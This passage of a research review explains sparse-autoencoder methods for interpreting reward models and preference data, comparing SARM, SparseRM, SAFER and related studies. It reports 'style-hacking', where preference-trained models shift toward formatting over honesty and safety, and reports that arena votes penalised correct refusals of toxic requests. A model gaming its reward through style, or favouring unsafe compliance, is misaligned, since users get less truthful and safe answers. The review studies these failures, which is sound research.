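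The sum also lets unrelated qualities offset one another. If the latents for harmful advice and calculations were active at equal strength, their contributions (−8.8 and +8.0) would nearly cancel, so a harmful answer full of calculations might lose very little. How often this happens depends on how strongly each latent usually activates.

In the fourth step, the layers below the encoder learned from the preference labels, so the labels could change which texts activate a latent as well as its weight. GPT-4o described the latents after this training, so the descriptions apply to the finished model, but some of the concepts may not have been in the original dictionary. This might also explain why the size of the code mattered so little. In a smaller SARM, increasing the number of active latents from 48 to 240 raised the overall benchmark score only from 62.0 to 62.9.

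On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM compared well with the models that Zhang and colleagues took from the benchmark's leaderboard:

| Reward model | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| SARM, random layer in place of the trained encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2, an ordinary reward model | 71.8 | 94.2 |
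| GPT-4.1 as judge | 72.3 | 87.3 |

SARM is no longer near the top, since the newer Skywork model that Xie and colleagues tested scored 86.5. Still, making the score readable evidently did not ruin it. SARM scored 5.2 points higher with the trained encoder than with a random layer of the same size. Nearly half of that gain came from one of the six categories, questions with several equally good answers. A comparison with an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained on the same pairs would be more informative, but the experiments do not include one.

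The researchers also picked the latent most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of other scores barely changed. The second result follows partly from the method, because changing a latent's weight cannot affect the score of any response on which that latent is inactive. The researchers acknowledge that unsupervised training gives "no guarantees" that the latents will match the concepts people want.

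### How the ranking treats rare latents

SARM learns a weight for every latent. Other systems rank the latents first and keep only a few, so the ranking formula matters a great deal.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, rank each latent by the difference between two frequencies:

score = share of preferred responses where it is active − share of rejected responses where it is active

SparseRM keeps the 128 highest-ranked and 128 lowest-ranked latents and measures how far the original activation points along each of their 256 directions. A small network turns these measurements into a reward. The language model stays frozen, so SparseRM trains less than 1 per cent as many parameters as the alternatives. With about 1,000 labelled training examples for each task, it was the most accurate of five reward models at judging truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

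SparseRM takes only directions from the dictionary and measures the original activation along them, so it can detect a weak signal that the encoder would have set to zero. It selects directions separately for each task. The language model's concepts stayed the same across tasks, but what counted as relevant changed with the labels, which shows how much the selection depends on them.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a different formula to find latents related to safety. They first train a reward model on about 102,000 safety preferences, then train an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on its activations. Safety data are scarce, so the autoencoder learns from general text before they fine-tune it on the safety preferences. For each latent, h⁺ is its total strength over all preferred responses, h⁻ is its total over all rejected ones, and

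s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all latents. Dividing by the total makes the score depend on how one-sided a latent is. C keeps latents with tiny totals from getting extreme scores by chance.

Suppose one latent responds to itemised lists and another to lethal drug doses. If every active latent has the same strength and 64 of the 16,384 are active at a time, as in SAFER, C is about 0.0078 per pair of responses.

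| Latent | Active in preferred responses | Active in rejected responses | SparseRM's score | SAFER's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised lists | 52% | 48% | +0.040 | +0.040 |
| Lethal doses | 0% | 0.1% | −0.001 | −0.114 |

SparseRM's formula scores the latent for lists 40 times as far from zero as the one for lethal doses, while SAFER's scores lethal doses almost three times as far from zero as lists. Neither formula accounts for the stakes. SAFER's favors lethal doses because it gives less weight to frequency, and it would equally favor a latent for a rare spelling quirk. It also needs enough data, because among 1,000 rejected responses the latent for lethal doses would be active about once, too rarely for any formula to distinguish it from chance.

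After ranking the latents, Shi and colleagues have GPT-4o rate the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. They keep the 32 latents rated 5. The method needs this second signal of relevance because preferred and rejected responses can differ in many ways besides safety.

The top-ranked latent, with a score of +0.59, shows why it is risky to rely on descriptions alone. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, so someone who had read only the description would probably have expected a negative score. But its positive score means it was more active in the *preferred* responses, perhaps because it activates on answers that mention a harm in order to reject it.

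### Reading what a dataset rewards

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the two stages to the text of preference data instead of a model's activations. It embeds each response in a pair, subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder's dictionary has only 32 latents, with about four active per pair. A latent might represent "uses emojis", and its sign shows which response uses more of them.

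GPT-5 describes each latent, and the researchers drop any description that fails to predict the latent's activity on new pairs. Only then do they use the labels, in a separate regression for each latent:

P(annotator chooses A over B) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

Here z is the latent's strength and ℓ is the difference in length, so b measures the latent's association with the choice beyond any preference for longer answers.

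The order of these steps separates *measurable* preferences, which are the ways the two responses differ regardless of what annotators chose, from *expressed* preferences, which are the differences that predict the annotators' choices. If both responses in every pair are honest, the labels cannot show whether annotators care about honesty, for the same reason that people's choices seldom show the value of avoiding boredom. Researchers can find this gap in the first stage, before paying for labels. For example, responses in PRISM often differed in whether the model engaged with a topic at all, while those in another dataset, Community Alignment, differed more in the content of the advice.

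The table gives some of the expressed preferences. The third column is the change, in percentage points, in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the trait.

| Dataset | Trait | Change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
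| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The most important result comes from LMArena, where the strongest preference in the data was against refusals. In pairs with large values of the refusal latent, one response typically refused a toxic request correctly and the other gave an unsafe answer. Inverse Constitutional AI, run on the same data, produced no principle about refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures a list of named traits, had found that arena votes did not actively encourage less harmful answers. This agrees with the new result, but *Feedback Forensics* could find it only because harmlessness was on its list.

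Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this latent was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other abilities did not decline. The researchers had found the latent through the labels, but its description and examples allowed them to judge that the labels were wrong. An information bottleneck trained on the same labels would have kept the dislike of refusals as relevant information.

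The examples for the sustainability latent suggest that annotators disliked advice about sustainability when they had asked about something else. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Although the latent predicts their choices well, it is therefore a poor guide to their values, and a reward model could wrongly apply the same penalty to questions where the environment matters.

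Using readable latents makes prediction less accurate. The researchers measure prediction by AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across five datasets, the latents averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) and large on Anthropic's data (0.587 against 0.789). On Anthropic's data, a classifier using the whole embedding scored only 0.647, so most of the loss occurred before the autoencoder was applied. An embedding of the response may not record whether the response suits the prompt or is correct.

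The autoencoder makes the embeddings easier for people to interpret. On average, 19.6 of its 32 latents had descriptions that reliably predicted their activity, compared with 4.9 of the 32 directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the directions of greatest variation.

The dictionary's small size is a choice, though. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the predictable preference signal. Movva and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries did not predict choices better on average. But on Community Alignment, a dictionary with 128 latents included 72 distinct, readable concepts, compared with 24 in the standard dictionary. The extra concepts may matter in some conversations even if they do little to improve average accuracy.

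### What preference training promotes

A dictionary can also show which concepts a language model uses more after training on preferences. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two Gemma 2 models and their public dictionaries, then trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken latents. They trained it on UltraFeedback preference pairs annotated by a reward model called ArmoRM. A language model used the latents' descriptions to sort them into three groups, which were "alignment" (such as honesty and safety), style (such as punctuation and lists), and everything else.

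In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of active latents concerned with style rose from 11.7 to about 42 per cent with the adapter, while the share concerned with alignment fell from 19.2 to about 9 per cent. To see which changes did the work, the researchers cancelled the adapter's effect on one category at a time. The preference loss, where lower is better, rose as follows:

| Model | Full adapter | Without alignment changes | Without style changes |
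|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Per latent, the style changes mattered about 37 times as much in the smaller model and nearly six times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". When they trained new adapters that could not change style latents, scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one.

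These results show which changes, among those this dictionary allows, most easily fit ArmoRM's labels. Ordinary preference training may change different things. The adapter also badly damaged the models. The larger one's score on school mathematics fell from 75.7 per cent to zero, whereas a version with ordinary preference training on all its weights scored 77.8. An adapter restricted to one layer and a fixed list of latents may change style because style is easiest to change with those latents. The sorting into categories was also only moderately reliable when people checked it. Even so, the finding fits the preference for headings and bold text on LMArena, and it is a reason to doubt that latents selected for how well they predict preferences represent values.

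### Judgements that change with the wording

Some of a reward model's preferences depend on details that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases where rewording that keeps the meaning reverses which response scores higher. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise these altered pairs, using either the reward model's activations or the latents of an autoencoder trained on those activations. The table gives the results for paraphrases of Anthropic's harmlessness data, where guessing would be right half the time. The last column gives the share of reversed preferences that the better of two latent-based repairs corrected.

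| Reward model | Recognised from activations | Recognised from latents | Preferences restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 56.1% | 94.9% | 44.0% |
| Beaver 7B | 54.1% | 92.1% | 65.3% |

The latents cannot contain more information than the activations from which the autoencoder computed them, so the dictionary must have made the information easier to use. Averaging may explain part of the difference. The researchers averaged both activations and latents over all the tokens in a response, but the autoencoder computed the latents at each token first. A brief, strong signal can disappear in the average of raw activations but survive in the average of a latent that was inactive at every other token.

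Recognising an unstable judgement was much easier than correcting it. On the Qwen model, the repair in the table also reduced the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6. The relevance signal in these experiments came from the researchers, who knew which pairs they had altered. Without those labels, a latent that reacts to a paraphrase cannot be distinguished from other latents.

### Would a simple probe do as well?

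If labels select the features, one might skip the dictionary and train a classifier, or probe, directly on the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as identifying front-page headlines or happy tweets. To probe the dictionary, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Their five baselines, including ordinary logistic regression, used the activations directly.

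Trying many autoencoders and reporting only the best would bias the comparison in favour of the dictionary. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without the dictionary-based probes in the quiver.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a dictionary-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made overall results slightly worse. The researchers had expected the dictionary to help in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful concepts might prevent overfitting. It gave no improvement on average when they cut the training data to as few as two examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression also did better than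 the dictionary-based probes with mislabelled examples, and usually with test data unlike the training data.

This is strong evidence against using a dictionary to detect something for which one already has labels. It is less decisive for grave and rare considerations, because 5 per cent is still 50 times the frequency of danger in the worked example, but nothing in the trend suggests that the dictionary would outperform the baselines at lower frequencies. The results on unstable judgements favour the dictionary. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found an apparent advantage for latents when a probe used many tokens, and it disappeared once they improved the baseline. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that its advantage held against additional baselines, so the results may differ because the tasks do.

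Peng and others (2025) give the usual defence of dictionaries in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Movva and colleagues cite the paper, and their own results support both parts of this advice. The latents predicted preferences less well than the embeddings did, but they revealed the dislike of refusals without anyone proposing it. A probe for that dislike would also have worked, but only if someone had thought to train it. Kantamneni and colleagues report that simple baselines could also uncover spurious correlations and labelling errors in their datasets, so the dictionaries' advantage in discovery may be smaller than it looks.

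Discovering value features also requires someone to interpret the latents. Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to do this for a dictionary of SARM's size, and SAFER queries GPT-4o about only the latents that best separate preferred from rejected responses. If annotators overlook a harm, its latent will score near zero and nobody will examine it, even though it is in the dictionary. People can easily read all 32 latents in the smaller dictionary, including those not reflected in the labels, but that dictionary has little room for a consideration that arises once in a thousand conversations.

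A language model could instead rate every latent in a large dictionary, and might well find harms that annotators miss. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's safety ratings of 500 randomly chosen latents were identical to people's more than 80 per cent of the time. Relevance would then depend on GPT-4o's idea of safety, applied to a short description of each latent.
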